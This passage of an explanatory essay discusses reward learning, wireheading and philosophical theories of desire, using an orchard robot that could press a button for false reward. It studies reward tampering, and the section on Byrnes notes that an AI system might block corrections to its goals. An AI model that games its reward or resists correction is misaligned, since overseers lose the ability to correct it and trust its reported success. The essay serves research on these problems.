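Hibbard shows in two toy environments that such an agent won't deceive itself. In one, the agent can see a switch that is set at random every four steps, and it earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next setting. It can also overwrite what it sees. If it keeps watching, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it can only guess, for an average of 0.5, so it keeps watching. It does this only because it needs the information, however. Hibbard notes that in an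 environment without chance, an agent with an accurate model would no longer gain anything by watching.

The harder problem is telling the robot what to count. It learns its own map of the orchard, so the designer has to describe apples before knowing how the map will represent them. Hibbard suggests supplying descriptions, pictures or other specifications for the agent to match to something in its learned model. If the specification is "red round things in the basket", it might match painted balls as well as apples, or nothing at all. Everitt and colleagues raise the same difficulty for rewards based on an agent's beliefs. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can gain by entering one of them. Hibbard also proves, under some assumptions, that an agent won't change its own utility function, because it judges the change by the function it already has, so it would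 keep a bad specification as well as a good one.

In an abstract version of the same idea, Alex Mennen suggested replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012). *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops the mathematics for a wide class of such functions. Wyeth and Hutter's agent assigns a utility to each whole history of actions and observations, and the observations needn't include a reward. They note that this may matter for AI safety, where a designer may want a goal that can be specified separately from the rest of the agent.

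Under some utility functions, such an agent has no best policy. In an example adapted from Wyeth and Hutter, the robot may pick only one apple, and picking it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. With no discounting and no time limit, waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter avoid this by requiring utility to be continuous, which means that events after step n can change the total by less and less as n grows. An ordinary discounted sum of rewards meets this condition, but the apple example doesn't, because however long the robot has waited, picking the apple can still raise its utility from 0 to almost 1.

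Another difficulty is that some programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop producing observations. If the agent treats this as a chance of dying, the designer has to assign utilities to histories that end. If those utilities are 0, an agent that receives only negative rewards will prefer to die. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing predictions as ignorance instead. One way to do this is to assume the worst continuation, but they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

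Their theorem shows that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function. The designer chooses the function, and whether the agent wireheads still depends on that choice. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function instead of a reward, and it uses the delusion box because its utility depends only on what it observes. A history also contains the agent's actions, so a designer could give zero utility to every history in which the robot presses the button. But this works only for shortcuts the designer has thought of.

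Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should learn its utility function. As Hibbard describes the idea, the agent holds a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on what it has observed. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that such an agent doesn't wirehead in the usual sense because the rule that turns histories into probabilities is part of the agent's definition, so physically altering the scorer doesn't alter the rule. The designer has to supply that rule instead of the goal, and a rule that counted every high reading as evidence that whatever preceded it was valuable would still lead the robot to the button.

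### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx offers a theory of this kind about people and other animals. He starts from what he calls the puzzle of reward, which is that few things in a human life seem able to play both of the roles that the standard theory gives reward. Reward updates the learner, so it should be something simple, like an innate signal triggered by sugar. But it is also what the learner tries to achieve, which means it should be something of basic value to the agent.

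One view, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, identifies reward with innate signals from things such as food, sex and bodily harm. He objects that this makes science and love mere means to those signals. It also implies that the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them, whereas people regard such behaviour as pathological and can resist it when they reflect. A nativist could reply that an innate signal may train people without being what they want, but this abandons the standard theory's claim that reward both trains the agent and is its target.

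The rival view identifies reward with reaching one's goals. Juechems and Summerfield argue for a version of it in *Where does value come from?*. They point out that animals in nature don't receive points for their actions. An animal senses the taste of an apple and has to work out what the taste is worth. They suggest that animals compare their present state with desired states, or setpoints, and that reward is how much the distance between them shrinks. This explains why water is worth more to a thirsty animal than to a sated one. They extend the idea to goals that people acquire, such as financial security.

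De Font-Reaulx objects that acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, which would itself need a target, and goals were supposed to supply that target. He also thinks that wanting to prove a theorem and responding to calories play very different roles in the mind. The first objection, about regress, is stronger, but it applies only if people acquire final goals by optimising for something. They might instead acquire them by imitation or simply by growing up.

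De Font-Reaulx's own proposal separates the two roles. Reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, basic value, which the mind represents and tries to maximise. He compares this with vision, where we use signals from the retina to judge how far away an object is, though the distance is not itself a signal. Basic value needn't correspond to anything in the world. In his example, Kurt optimises for holiness, and we could explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing is holy. His dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, generalises this into the claim that rational agents treat an option's value much as they treat its weight, as something that exists independently of them and that they can estimate.

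Formally, the model adds a hidden parameter θ to the Markov decision process. This parameter fixes the basic value u_θ of each transition, and the agent never observes it directly. After each step, the agent receives a signal o and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new P(θ) ∝ P(o | transition, θ) × old P(θ)

It then chooses actions by their expected basic value, averaged over the possible values of θ. The standard model is the special case where the signal and the basic value are the same.

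In the orchard, the robot's behaviour depends heavily on the term P(o | transition, θ), which describes how signals come about. Suppose the robot begins 90% sure that only apples have value and 10% sure that readings do. It presses the button and sees a 5. If it knows about the wire from the button to the scorer, it expected a 5 on either hypothesis, so it learns nothing about value. Pressing is still worth 0.1 × 40 = 4, less than the 10 from picking, and the robot returns to the tree as long as the trip back is worthwhile. But suppose it believes that readings normally match value and that, if only apples matter, a 5 with no apple has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The same reading then raises its probability that readings have value to about 99%, and it keeps pressing.

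De Font-Reaulx accordingly attaches a condition to his result. The agent's estimates converge on the true basic value if its model is well specified and the evidence isn't systematically misleading. He also shows that an agent can do without Bayes' rule. Ordinary temporal-difference learning converges on the right values, assuming a separate entry in memory for each state, if the signal is correct on average for every transition:

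average of o for a transition = u_θ of that transition

A faulty scorer that gives 0 for half the apples and 2 for the other half satisfies this condition because the average is still 1. The button fails it because it gives 5 where the basic value is 0. De Font-Reaulx's own example of a failure is an agent for which healthy eating has value but whose signal responds to sugar.

This weakens the claim that evidentialist agents don't wirehead. The temporal-difference update is the same calculation whether we regard its input as the target or as evidence about the target, so a robot that learns this way will come to value the button on either interpretation. The protection against wireheading comes from the agent's understanding of what caused the signal. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. But people who know exactly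 how a drug works can still become addicted to it, which suggests that people can at best partly discount such rewards.

### Whose value, and what counts as evidence?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, has a similar design. A robot tries to maximise a person's reward function without knowing what it is, and learns about it from what the person does. Everitt and colleagues classify this as direct learning, the approach in the last row of the table above. In de Font-Reaulx's theory, the agent instead learns from its own reward signal, and the value it estimates is whatever its own mind is trying to track.

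Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a direct learner gains only information by influencing its evidence. This is mostly desirable, although a robot might interrogate someone by force to learn what they want. The greater weakness is that the designer has to supply the model of how evidence arises, and the robot can't check that model against its experience because it never observes the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people usually choose actions that serve their goals, but that doesn't describe data the robot has corrupted.

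John Wentworth and David Lorell make a proposal closer to de Font-Reaulx's in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They point out that people often say they believed they wanted something until they tried it and were disappointed, and that such remarks assume people can be wrong about their own values. In their example, someone eats escamoles, enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. The person then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgust and lowers their estimate of how good the food is. They raise it again when they hear that escamoles are healthy, with no reward signal involved. Later, they reflect that people are automatically averse to eating insects, so the disgust is weak evidence about their values, and they partly reverse the earlier downgrade.

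Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Once one cause accounts for the evidence, it supports the other causes less. The robot that knows about the wire reasons the same way about the reading of 5. The example is good evidence that people reason about their values as if there were something to find out. It is weaker evidence that there was something to find out, since someone whose tastes had changed might describe the experience in the same words.

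### A planner whose desires come from training

A planner can also learn from reward without using the reward function to choose its plans. Steve Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* describes this arrangement in the human brain and in future AI systems that might work like it. The agent scores the plans it imagines with a learned value function. The reward function scores only what actually happens, and its signal then adjusts the value function. The learned values act as the agent's desires, and they can differ from the reward function wherever the agent lacks experience.

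Suppose the robot learned in the fenced orchard to value an apple at 1. It has never pressed the button, and its value function assigns 0 to pressing it. When the fence comes down, the robot imagines ten steps of picking, worth 10, and eight presses of the button, worth 0. It stays at the tree even if it can predict that the scorer would read 5, because it doesn't use the predicted reading to evaluate its plans.

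If the robot does press the button, perhaps by accident, the reward function raises the learned value of a press. With a step size of 0.1, that value rises from 0 to 0.5 after the first press, 0.95 after the second and about 1.36 after the third. After the second press, the robot values eight presses at 7.6, still less than ten apples. After the third, it values them at about 10.8, so if it starts at the tree with a full battery, it will now plan to go to the button. It has acquired a new desire through three accidental presses, without planning to acquire it.

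As in Turner's argument, a robot that foresees this change may avoid the button to protect its present values. Byrnes compares it to people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would score the drug highly, but their value function gives the plan of taking it a low score, and they act on that score. Some people even change their own reward function to match their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This is less reassuring for designers, since an AI system might block corrections to its goals in the same way. The reward function could penalise such a plan only after the agent had carried it out.

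Byrnes and de Font-Reaulx therefore explain differently why a person avoids the drug. On de Font-Reaulx's theory, a well-informed person discounts the drug's signal as misleading evidence. On Byrnes's account, the person avoids the signal because it would change what they want whether or not they knew its source. Addiction among people who understand their drug fits Byrnes's account more easily. De Font-Reaulx's example of a person who wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories fits either account, provided that new information can affect the learned values.

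Designers who use this arrangement have to decide how long training should keep changing the agent's desires. If it continues indefinitely, the desires come to match the reward function too closely, including its errors, such as the button. If the designer stops the updates before the fence comes down, the robot will keep wanting apples, but it will also never learn that rotten ones aren't worth picking. Byrnes describes both risks and says he has no elegant solution.

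### Where search programs fit

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines two of these ways of scoring. It uses the rules of the game to search through possible continuations. If a continuation reaches the end of the game, the rules determine whether it is a win, a draw or a loss, which is a fixed function of a predicted outcome. Most continuations stop earlier, and a network trained on the results of past games estimates how good the position is. This network is a learned value function like the one in Byrnes's account.

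AlphaZero cannot plan to get a false score, because its model contains only the board and not the computer that records the result. For the same reason, an orchard robot whose simulator contains only trees and apples could not plan to press the button. If the designer added the button and the scorer to the simulator and had the search add up the scorer's readings, the same search would find the plan worth 40.

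AlphaZero's successor MuZero learns to predict rewards and values from experience, and its search uses those predictions rather than rules it has been given. A robot built this way would plan to press the button if it had pressed it often enough in training to predict the 5. In that sense its plans do aim at predicted reward. But it may have learned only that this button, seen from this angle, goes with a high number. If so, when the designer connects a lever in place of the button, as in the earlier test, the robot will keep predicting a 5 for the button until a press brings nothing.

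## What do philosophical theories of desire say about a reward learner?

Whether a robot that plans for predicted reward also desires reward depends on what a desire is. Philosophers developed theories of desire for people and animals, in whom acting, feeling, evaluating and learning normally go together. A designer can build a robot that does only some of these, so theories that imply the same desires in people may imply different ones in the robot.

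The easiest case to start with is the robot that has learned to pick apples in the fenced orchard.

### Trying to get something

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) quotes Elizabeth Anscombe in support of this theory: "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get".

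On this theory the robot desires apples, but it also desires high readings and lighter branches, because picking apples brings those about just as reliably. On a more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about. Suppose the fence comes down and the robot knows about the button. If it is now disposed to press the button, it desires high readings, and if it stays at the tree, it may desire apples. A robot with only trained habits has no beliefs about what its movements cause, so on this version it desires nothing.

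The philosopher Warren Quinn's Radioman is a well-known counterexample. Radioman is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios to be on. If we insist that he does, then desiring something amounts to little more than steering towards it, and the orchard robot would easily qualify.

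### Pleasure and apparent goodness

Radioman feels no pleasure. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be the case and displeased when it doesn't. Galen Strawson supports this theory with the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that Tan also discusses in *Can machines have desires?* They can't move, but they feel hope on sunny days and despair on cloudy ones. They seem to want sunshine although they could never do anything to get it.

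A reward of 1 is not evidence of pleasure, so we have no reason to think the orchard robot has desires in this sense. If it did feel pleasure when it got an apple, the theory would imply that it desired the apple. It would desire reward only if it were pleased that the reading was high.

Some experiments suggest that people can want things that give them no pleasure. Tan describes one in which people addicted to heroin pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a small dose of morphine. They wouldn't do this for salt water. But subjects in a separate study rated the same dose of morphine as worthless. A defender of the pleasure theory could say that this behaviour, like Radioman's, shows a compulsion rather than a desire.

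Radioman also sees nothing good about a radio being on. On good-based theories, to desire something is to believe that it is good. In versions by Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie, it is instead for the thing to *appear* good, much as a stranger can look like someone famous. One argument for this view is that it is hard to make sense of a person who claims to want something that doesn't seem good to them in any way. One objection is that rats want to get away from cats but probably have no concept of goodness.

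Reinforcement learning offers one way to explain how rats could have desires if desiring something means that it appears good. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) argues that minds represent states of affairs as better or worse, and not only in conscious judgments. If a stored value is enough to make something appear good, then rats and a robot with a table of values can both have desires. The robot would desire apples and the steps that lead to them, since both have high values. If appearing good requires a thought about goodness, neither the rats nor the robot would have desires.

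### Functions and interpretations

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau keep the connection between desire and action but define desires by their function, which is to produce actions that satisfy them. This definition handles another of Stampe's examples, in which a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and the belief makes the player serve that way. The player doesn't want to double-fault, and the belief doesn't count as a desire to do so because causing a double fault isn't its function.

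To apply this theory to the robot, we need to know what functions the states of a trained network have. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares training with natural selection. Both preserve some features because of their effects, and a feature's function is to produce the effects that explain why it lasted. The robot's picking routine put apples in the basket, which raised the reading and so strengthened the routine. We say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to leave descendants, and by analogy the routine's function is to collect apples. But picking an apple would not have strengthened the routine if the scorer had missed it, and a false reading would have strengthened whatever the robot had just done. This suggests that the routine's function is to raise the reading. In the fenced orchard, the reading rose when the robot collected an apple and only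 then, so the robot's history doesn't determine which of these is the routine's function.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has whatever desires make the best sense of its behaviour. This fits the way we learn what other people want, mostly by watching and listening to them. On this view, the robot desires apples if "it wants apples" predicts its movements better than a list of habits does. But inside the fence, "it wants high readings" predicts them equally well. Radioman is a problem for this theory too, because "he wants radios on" predicts his behaviour perfectly.

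Interpretationists also have to exclude puppets. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini propose that a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This rules out a puppet, because the puppeteer intends each movement, but not the trained robot, whose designer needn't have any beliefs about its particular movements.

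### The reward theory of desire

Timothy Schroeder, later with Nomy Arpaly, developed a theory that explains desire in terms of learning. On this theory, to desire something intrinsically is to "constitute" it as a reward, meaning that representing it, in perception or thought, helps to drive a particular kind of learning signal. Pober retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a more experienced partner. Juan matches his partner's step, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a signal that makes the same step more likely next time, then the smile, or what it signified, was a reward. On this theory, Juan wanted something like his partner's approval, whether or not he had ever thought about it.

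The argument for the theory resembles the reasoning that led chemists to identify water with H₂O. People could recognise water by its look and taste long before anyone discovered the compound that explains them. Similarly, we recognise desires by their effects on actions, feelings and thoughts. Schroeder traces these effects to a single cause in the brain, the reward system, which releases dopamine and outputs a learning signal. As evidence, Tan points out that severe Parkinson's disease, which kills cells in this system, can leave people unable to move voluntarily. Many drugs that cause pleasure also act on the system. But rats with extensive damage to it still seem to enjoy sugar, which suggests that the system is a cause of pleasure rather than pleasure itself. Pober cautions that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain structures Schroeder picks out compute reward.

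Suppose the orchard scorer identifies apples through a camera. When an apple appears in the basket, the scorer sends a reward of 1, and the training algorithm strengthens the robot's picking. A representation of an apple drives the learning signal, so the system constitutes apples as a reward and therefore desires apples. The signal is part of what it is to desire apples, but that doesn't make it the object of the desire, just as a belief that it's raining isn't about neurons.

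To desire reward, the system would have to represent the reward signal itself, and this representation would have to drive learning. A designer could arrange this by adding a second reward function that reads the first one's output and gives a reward whenever that output is high, but ordinary reinforcement learning has no such loop.

Applying the theory to the robot raises two further questions, the first of which is what has the desire. An animal's reward system is inside its head, but the robot's scorer may be a separate machine with its own camera. If so, the desire belongs to the robot, scorer and training algorithm together, not to the trained network alone.

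If the button sends a 5 down a wire, the signal will train the robot to press the button. But no representation produced that signal, so by the theory's definition it doesn't amount to a desire to press. If the button instead lowers a picture of apples, the scorer misclassifies the picture as apples, and the system still desires apples. This assumes that the scorer's internal state means "apple" and not "red patch on camera", and Tan relies on a theory that derives such meanings from functions. Tan concludes that actor-critic learners, a common kind of program, can plausibly have desires. In these programs, the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates values and sends the actor a learning signal.

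The reward theory avoids the original Radioman example, because a mere disposition to turn on radios doesn't constitute them as rewards. But Pober mentions a modified Radioman who differs only in that his reward system produces the right signal when he turns on a radio. If we still doubt that he wants the radios on, the reward theory has much the same problem as the action theory. The orchard robot is like this modified Radioman, with apples in place of radios. The reward theory also implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, if it could represent things and learn in the right way.

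### Received or expected reward?

On Pober's account, the reward system continually computes the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects, and uses the difference as its learning signal. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with states of the part that registers received reward. Pober keeps most of their theory but identifies desires with states of the part that computes expected reward.

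Pober motivates the change with two examples. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, Marge desired frog legs all along, and Homer hadn't desired a Milky Way since childhood. It seems more natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire when she tried the frog legs, and that Homer wanted the Milky Way and was disappointed.

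Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge may always have desired food that tastes like chicken, without knowing that frog legs do. Homer may have desired a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober accepts that this reply is coherent, but objects that we wouldn't intuitively attribute these desires to Marge and Homer.

The orchard robot could be in Marge's position. Suppose the scorer gives 1 for a pear as well as for an apple, but the robot has never picked a pear and expects no reward from one. On the original theory, the robot already desires pears as much as apples. On the revised theory, it doesn't desire them yet, but the desire will grow as each pear it picks raises the reward it expects from the next.

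Pober's positive account draws on an experiment from 1992 in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine neurons responded when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons responded to the light and no longer to the juice. Temporal-difference learning gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the learning signal (reward, plus the new estimate, minus the old estimate) is:

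| | When the light blinks | When the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

On the revised theory, a monkey desires juice if its reward system expects juice to be rewarding. The desire is a readiness to produce a learning signal in response to cues for juice, such as the light. This kind of expectation differs from an ordinary belief, such as Marge's belief that she would hate frog legs. Homer's watering mouth showed an expectation of this kind.

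Pober's main argument is about timing. Desires cause us to try to get things, so they must be active before we get them. The system registers received reward only after the thing arrives, which is too late to cause the attempt. But expected reward rises as soon as the system detects that it might get the thing.

This argument works well for a robot that acts on learned values, but less well for one that plans. Before it moves, a planner can apply its reward function to an apple it only imagines. Arpaly and Schroeder allow thoughts as well as perceptions to drive the learning signal, so they could perhaps say that something similar happens when a person imagines a meal.

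Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea, because predictions are true or false and desires are not. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as "it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow", and differ only in how we should use them. If it turns out cloudy, I should give up the belief, but if I had a machine that controlled the weather, I should use it to satisfy the desire. A reward learner, however, uses its expectations in both ways. It acts to get what it expects to be rewarding, and it lowers the expectation when the result is less rewarding than expected, as it would correct a belief. People's desires often change in this way too, and someone disappointed by a Milky Way probably won't buy another.

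The choice between the theories affects how we judge addiction. On Pober's reading of research by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who interpret the reward system differently, chronic drug use makes the system persistently overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. For Arpaly and Schroeder, the overestimate adds motivation beyond the addict's desire for the drug. They think we should judge people by their desires, so an addict is less to blame than someone equally motivated by desire alone. This argument fails if the expectation of reward is itself the desire, because the addict then has a very strong desire. Pober adds that there may well be other reasons to blame addicts less.

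### Reward functions, value functions and the end of training

The original theory roughly matches desires to the reward function, and the revised theory roughly matches them to the value function. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* uses an analogy that fits the revised theory better. It compares a model-based learner to an agent with desires, paired with a little demon that manipulates those desires, and the demon corresponds to the reward function.

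In the orchard with two trees, reaching the halfway point earns a reward of 0 but has a value of 4.5, because it leads to five apples. On the original theory, the robot doesn't intrinsically desire to reach the halfway point. Haas defends an alternative, the valuational theory, which says that attributing either reward or expected value to something is enough for desiring it. This includes instrumental desires, so the robot does desire to reach the halfway point. For Pober, the halfway point is only a cue, and the desire is for the apples it predicts. But Pober also requires a real association between the cue and what it predicts. A table that contains only the number 4.5 doesn't record that the number came from apples. So a robot with such a table expects reward, but it is unclear whether it desires anything in particular.

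The two theories also have trouble once training stops. On the original theory, desiring apples means being organised so that representing apples would help produce a learning signal. If the designer unplugs the scorer and the training algorithm, the robot loses the desire, although it picks apples just as before. If the designer instead leaves both running but sets the step size to 0, the robot still produces the signal but learns nothing from it. Tan's version requires only the signal, so the desire would survive. It is hard to believe that what the robot wants depends on whether a scorer is plugged in when its output is not used.

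This problem hardly arises in people, because the reward system is involved in both learning and acting, as Parkinson's disease shows. But a designer can remove the robot's ability to learn and leave its behaviour intact. Evidence that one system does both in the human brain doesn't show whether learning or acting matters for desire when the two are separated.

The revised theory does somewhat better here, because a robot that chooses by learned values still expects reward from apples after its last update, though it no longer produces the learning signals that Pober's definition also mentions. A policy trained by REINFORCE may contain no estimate of reward, in which case neither theory attributes a desire to it after training.

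Planners are an even harder case for the original theory. Suppose a robot adds up the apples it expects to collect and learns only its map of the orchard. When it makes a mistake, it corrects its prediction of what will happen, not of how rewarding something will be. Since it does no reward learning, the robot has no desires on the original theory, however carefully it plans to fill its basket. A defender could compare this with Hilary Putnam's imaginary liquid, which looks and tastes like water but isn't water because its chemical composition is different. The robot would then have something that works like a desire but isn't one. This position is consistent, but we would still need a word for what the robot has, and we would need to know about it to predict what the robot will do.

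On the revised theory, this robot can desire apples, if a forecast of apples counts as expected reward. The theory gives a less natural account of a planner that adds up readings. This planner expects pressing the button to be rewarding, so the theory implies that it desires to press the button. If the designer connects a lever instead and the planner understands the change, it now desires to press the lever. On the action theory, the planner has wanted high readings all along and has acquired a new belief about how to get them. This account is simpler, and it explains why the planner can switch to the lever without any further reward.

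### Agency without desire

A system without desires might still be an agent in some basic sense. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour counts as action if the system learned to produce it in response to an internal state, partly because that state is correlated with something in the world. For example, a bird learns to peck at red pellets because a state of its visual system indicates that red pellets are present.

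Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program from 2012 that learned to label pictures, would then count as an agent. It learned to answer "panda" when a certain internal pattern appeared, because that pattern was correlated with pandas. But its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, was different because its moves changed what appeared on the screen. It learned to make moves that scored nothing at the time but led to higher scores later.

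Butlin therefore proposes that an agent must meet two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively, in response to inputs, because of a process that includes learning. Second, this process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes. A reinforcement learner meets both conditions, even without a model of its surroundings. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that learners that search ahead with a model can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

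Butlin's conditions concern how a system came to behave as it does, so a frozen policy is still an agent. But if a designer trains a second network to copy the first one's movements, by showing it the correct movement for each camera image, the copy isn't an agent, even if it behaves identically. Similarly, a planner isn't an agent if its designer supplied the whole model and it learned nothing. Butlin accepts the same conclusion about a "swampman", an exact replica of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp and so has no history of learning. A history of learning can explain why a network behaves as it does, but if we already know how the network works, Butlin's distinction between the original and its copy doesn't help us predict what either will do.

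*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that an agent must be able to model what would happen if it acted differently, which excludes model-free learners. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, however, Spurrett credits these learners with preferences, a simple form of desire, because they rank actions in each situation and can do well without any beliefs about how the world works. Spurrett takes this as proof that preferences can exist without beliefs and might have evolved first. One objection is that the learner must at least recognise its present situation, which might count as a belief. Spurrett replies that even a primitive belief must be usable when the thing it is about is absent. If Spurrett is right, an action theory that requires beliefs leaves out the simplest desires.

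Butlin's account of agency explains a learner's outputs by their contribution to greater reward over an episode, which suggests that the learner's goal is reward. But a goal in this sense is only a standard by which the system's behaviour succeeds or fails, and Butlin distinguishes having such a goal from having a goal in mind.

According to slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin argued in 2024 that even a system that represents its goals may not have desires, since Radioman's state also combines with his beliefs to produce action. Butlin adds two requirements. The state must play a part in practical reasoning, and the system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent, for instance through a shared reward signal or frustration when they conflict. The robot that plans for apples arguably meets the first requirement but not the second, because its designer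 fixed its goal. The robot with a table of values has a shared reward signal but doesn't reason. The slides raise the question of whether these conditions are necessary for desire or merely typical of human desires.

### Four robots compared

The table below applies the theories to four orchard robots. The tabular learner stores a value for each action in each state and is still learning inside the fence. The table counts the scorer's camera as part of this system. The frozen policy is a network that REINFORCE trained inside the fence. It consists only of habits, and the designer has since unplugged the scorer. The two planners have learned their own maps, which include the button. One adds up the readings it expects, and the other adds up the apples it expects. The entry for good-based theories assumes that a stored or calculated value can make something appear good.

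| Theory | Tabular learner | Frozen policy | Planner over reward signals | Planner over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based, with beliefs | Desires nothing | Desires nothing | Desires high readings | Desires apples |
| Pleasure-based | Nothing, unless it has feelings | Nothing, unless it has feelings | Nothing, unless it has feelings | Nothing, unless it has feelings |
| Good-based | Apples and the steps towards them | Nothing | High readings | Apples |
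| Functional | Apples or high readings | Apples or high readings | High readings | Apples |
| Interpretationist | Apples or high readings, if this predicts better than habits | Apples or high readings, if this predicts better than habits | High readings | Apples |
| Original reward theory | Apples | Nothing | Nothing, unless reward also trains it | Nothing, unless reward also trains it |
| Revised reward theory | Expects reward, but it is unclear from what | Nothing | Pressing the button, more than apples | Apples, if a forecast of them counts as expected reward |
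| Butlin's account of agency | Minimal agent | Minimal agent | Can act for reasons | Can probably act for reasons |

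## What form could an explicit objective take?

Of the four robots in the table, the planner over outcomes has the clearest objective, because its designer told it what to count. "Apples in the basket" describes something in the world that anyone can check by looking in the basket. A stream of rewards lacks that content, so if the robot's log shows rewards of 0, 0 and 1, nobody can tell from the numbers whether it picked an apple or pressed a badly wired button.

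A designer can also reuse parts of the statement in others, such as "pears in the basket" or "apples in the basket before noon". The designer can replace "apples" with "pears" without changing the robot's map of the orchard.

### Combining goals and combining behaviours

Abel and Ho show why it matters that the parts belong to the goal and not to the behaviour. A rat wants a large cheese that it sees ahead. If it also wants a small blue one, its best path bends to pick that up on the way, and if it wants a small pink one instead of the blue one, the best path bends the other way.

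Now suppose the rat wants all three. If it averages the two paths, the bends cancel out and it walks straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. If it combines the goals and then plans, it finds a path that collects everything. Each original path was the best for its own goal, but their average is a poor path for any of these goals. So a system that has stored only behaviours can't reliably combine them, but one that has stored goals can combine those and plan new behaviour.

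### A reward machine for an errand

Suppose the orchard robot's errand is to "fetch an apple, then take it to the kitchen, never crossing the flowerbed". Rewarding the robot whenever it enters the kitchen won't work, because it should get the reward only if it has already fetched an apple.

A reward machine handles this by keeping track of the stage the task has reached. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple version as a finite set of states, a starting state, rules for moving between states when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. Their own example is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations, and the orchard errand has the same structure:

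| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | steps on the flowerbed | Failed | 0 |
| Searching | picks an apple | Carrying | 0 |
| Searching | anything else | Searching | 0 |
| Carrying | steps on the flowerbed | Failed | 0 |
| Carrying | enters the kitchen | Delivered | 1 |
| Carrying | anything else | Carrying | 0 |

The machine starts in "searching" and stops at "delivered" or "failed". If the robot visits the kitchen first, the machine stays in "searching" and gives 0. If the robot then picks an apple and returns to the kitchen, the machine moves to "carrying" and then to "delivered", and gives 1.

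As in the lamp example, adding memory to the state makes the reward Markovian. If we pair the world state with the machine state, "about to enter the kitchen, carrying" always earns 1 and "about to enter the kitchen, searching" always earns 0, so any ordinary learning algorithm can use the reward.

The pairs also let the robot act differently in the same place. Suppose a gate is one step from both the tree and the kitchen. With γ = 0.9, the pair "gate, searching" has a value of 0.81, because the reward comes on the third step, and the best move is towards the tree. The pair "gate, carrying" has a value of 1, and the best move is towards the kitchen. A robot that tracked only its location couldn't choose correctly in both cases.

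Writing the task down in this way makes some mistakes easier to find. In the table above, if the robot drops its apple after picking it, the machine stays in "carrying", and the robot can collect its reward with an empty gripper. The designer can fix this by adding a row that sends the machine back to "searching" when the apple falls. But the table doesn't reveal errors in detecting the events. A separate rule, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call a labelling function, determines whether "picks an apple" has happened, and a picture of an apple might cause a false detection.

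A learning algorithm can also use the machine's structure. When the robot enters the kitchen without an apple, it earns nothing, but the algorithm can calculate from the machine that the same step would have earned 1 in the "carrying" state. Toro Icarte and colleagues add such imagined experiences to the real ones, so the robot learns the way to the kitchen even from a trip that earned nothing.

Another of their methods learns a separate behaviour for each move of the machine, and it has a version of the rat's problem. Suppose one tree is one step from the robot and six from the kitchen, while another is three steps from the robot and two from the kitchen. The behaviour for fetching an apple goes to the tree nearer the robot, so the errand takes seven steps instead of five.

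### The same errand in logic and as a program

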